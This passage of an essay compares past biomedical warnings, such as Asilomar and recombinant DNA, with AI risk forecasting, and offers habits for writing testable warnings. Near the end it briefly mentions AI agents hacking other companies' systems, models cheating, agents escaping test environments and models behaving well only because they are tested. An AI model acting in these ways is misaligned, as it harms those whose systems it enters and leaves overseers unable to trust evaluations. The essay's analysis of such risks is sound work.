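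The number of people involved also affects whether voluntary limits work. A voluntary halt worked for the few laboratories that could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, but not for the many that could use CRISPR. AI resembles both cases, because only a few companies can afford to train the most powerful models and could in principle agree on limits, but millions of people can misuse a model once it is public.

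Lazar probably exaggerates how much more easily AI designers can change their product than biologists can. Biologists also redesigned their products, including the viruses that had caused leukaemia. AI developers can revise a model much faster, but they cannot reliably remove a behaviour such as cheating.

### Asilomar and AI safety

Grace studied Asilomar in 2015 to find out whether work on AI risks was unusually unlikely to succeed. She compared the two cases on six features: how new the danger was, how many leading scientists took it seriously, how complicated the prediction was, whether the precautions would be useful anyway, whether people could learn as they went, and how far ahead they acted.

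She found the dangers of AI and of the experiments discussed at Asilomar about equally hard to reason about. In both cases, she thought, a mistake might be too terrible to learn from. AI seemed the stranger problem because people feared outcomes, such as total unemployment or rule by machines, for which nobody had ready-made policies. The biggest difference was in timing, since Asilomar dealt with experiments that laboratories could already do, whereas most people working on AI risk expected the danger to be at least fifteen years away.

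Expert support also differed. Famous molecular biologists led the call for caution in 1974, but in 2015, as Grace put it, "AI researchers are rarely the people leading action on AI risk".

That is no longer true. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. More recently, over 1,350 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to find ways to manage the speed of AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. The danger also seems closer, because AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems. On both points AI now looks more like recombinant DNA in 1975 than it did when Grace wrote.

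But expert concern about AI has not produced the same result. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, and no major laboratory announced one. Grace's account suggests some reasons. NIH funded most of the relevant biology and could make its guidelines a condition of its grants, but AI companies have no common funder. The astronomer Martin Rees told her that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure are stronger. Berg thought scientists should win public support before commercial interests become involved, and in AI they already are.

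Grace also reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. The same bias probably affects AI companies, which is a good reason not to let a company be the only judge of its own model.

### Too early in biology, too late in AI

Many biomedical warnings concerned technology that was still far off. The President's Commission discussed engineered intelligence in 1982, and neuroethicists feared mind reading from 2002 on, but neither has been achieved. Readers might conclude that warnings about new technologies are usually premature.

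Recent forecasts suggest that people tend to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

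The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

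Forecasts over short periods did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares AI results for 2025 with a survey of forecasters. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters were also fairly close on most other tests. The exception was Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters for predicting harm because Cybench tests hacking skill.

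Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, trials to finish and children to reach adulthood, while AI developers can test a new model in hours. So it makes sense that the same degree of caution would lead to opposite errors in the two fields.

But these forecasts were about AI's abilities rather than its effects on people. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. The warnings about GPT-2 and election propaganda were also premature. Ethicists should therefore expect new abilities sooner than seems natural, but allow for a delay before those abilities have effects. The delay may be short for hacking, where an AI agent can do damage by itself, and longer where millions of people first have to change their habits.

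### Five habits for people who write warnings

The most useful habit would be to give each warning a probability and a date, which the 2018 warning about conscious brain organoids lacked. A good warning about AI would read: "There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 a regulator will confirm that an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers." The number may be wrong, but people can check the forecast and learn from it.

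Probability estimates are also becoming cheaper to produce. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, which used to take a team of experts weeks to answer and cost thousands of dollars. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), ten professional forecasters outscored the ten best AI systems, but by too little to rule out chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won easily. Ethical warnings are harder to evaluate because they usually involve conditional questions, such as "if companies release this, what will happen?", which Alexander lists among the remaining challenges.

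In *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020) deliberately leave out probabilities, preferring to explore a wide range of plausible stories. They distinguish facts that researchers could find out, such as how fast false news spreads, from pure chance, such as whether one fake video becomes popular. Researchers may also overlook something important, such as social media. This is a fair reason for caution about numerical forecasts, since even a careful probability can't account for a factor nobody considered.

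People most often forgot ordinary commercial failure, so it should come first on the list. Before discussing whether an implant changes its user's identity, an ethicist should ask what happens if the maker runs out of money. The same question applies to chatbots. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is seeking to sell nearly all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also reports high development costs and more than $50 million of debt.

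The service has kept running, so its users have not been abandoned as Second Sight's were. But they told its chatbots private things, and a bankrupt company's records are an asset it may try to sell. According to TechSpot, 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats.

Asking more people may help to fill such gaps. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) drew on paid online workers' explanations of how several hundred algorithms used by American governments might harm society, with up to five explanations per algorithm. Each extra person added new concerns, though the gains began to level off. The study does not show that the predicted harms occur.

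A warning should also name who would cause the harm. Critics of research cloning named the wrong people, and early work on deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings of real people) made a similar mistake by concentrating on elections. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornographic, and a rule for political campaigns would not apply to the people who made those videos.

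Ethicists should match their work to the maturity of the technology. de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, builds on a nine-level scale that engineers use to describe how close a technology is to the market. At levels 1 to 3, during basic research, ethicists would examine the promises people make about the technology and the assumptions behind them. At levels 4 to 6, once prototypes exist, they can start to study likely consequences. At levels 7 to 9, they should look closely at particular uses and effects. Deep brain stimulation was already an approved treatment when ethicists were quoting the patient who felt like an electric doll, so on de Jong's scale they should have been counting how many patients felt that way.

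AI is hard to place on the scale. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, which puts it at level 9, but the next update may add an ability that nobody has studied. Rating each use separately would be better. Strict matching could also exclude useful early advice, such as the practical advice Aach's group gave about embryo models years before advanced ones existed. De Jong allows exceptions when an unlikely harm would be very large.

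Finally, people should check old warnings against what happened. NIH did so with recombinant DNA, which is why a false alarm did so little lasting damage, but the genome ethics programme apparently never has. Some AI forecasters now check their own predictions in public. Todd graded his, and in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI forecaster, evaluates an essay he wrote in 2021. Self-grading is better than nothing, but someone else should grade the predictions, because forecasters can interpret words like "roughly" in their own favour.

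### Harms with no second chance

All this advice assumes that people can learn from mistakes, but many researchers think AI could cause a disaster that leaves nobody able to learn from it. This is no longer a fringe concern. Idaho's lawsuit against OpenAI refers to "a plausible threat of civilisational collapse", and Xinhua reports that some of the states' demands would restrict self-improving AI unless its makers can show it is aligned with human values.

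The biomedical record provides little evidence about the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a warning of extinction that came true.

Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about how likely one is. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year, another puts it at 0.01%, and both seem equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, the first expert would still have about a 48% chance of being right, because a 1% annual risk leaves a 90% chance of ten years without one (0.99¹⁰). Checking old warnings would therefore hardly help in choosing between the two estimates.

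The best reply is to forecast smaller events that would come first. Grace's example is the collapse of an ocean current. Nobody can practise preventing it, but if scientists know that carbon dioxide makes it more likely, they can measure carbon dioxide. She found no strong equivalent for AI in 2015, but there are now some candidates, such as how often models cheat and how often agents escape test environments. A forecaster can give dates and probabilities for these, and a regulator can respond before anything irreversible happens.

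But this reply depends on accurate measurements, and a trained model may behave well because it is being tested, which would make the results misleadingly good. Bacteria could not do this, so the case for precaution is stronger for AI than it was for recombinant DNA. That case supports slowing down or limiting some systems before there is proof of harm. Berg's committee also called for precautions before there was proof, although its main fear turned out to be a false alarm. How much delay is justified depends on the probability of harm, about which experts still disagree widely.
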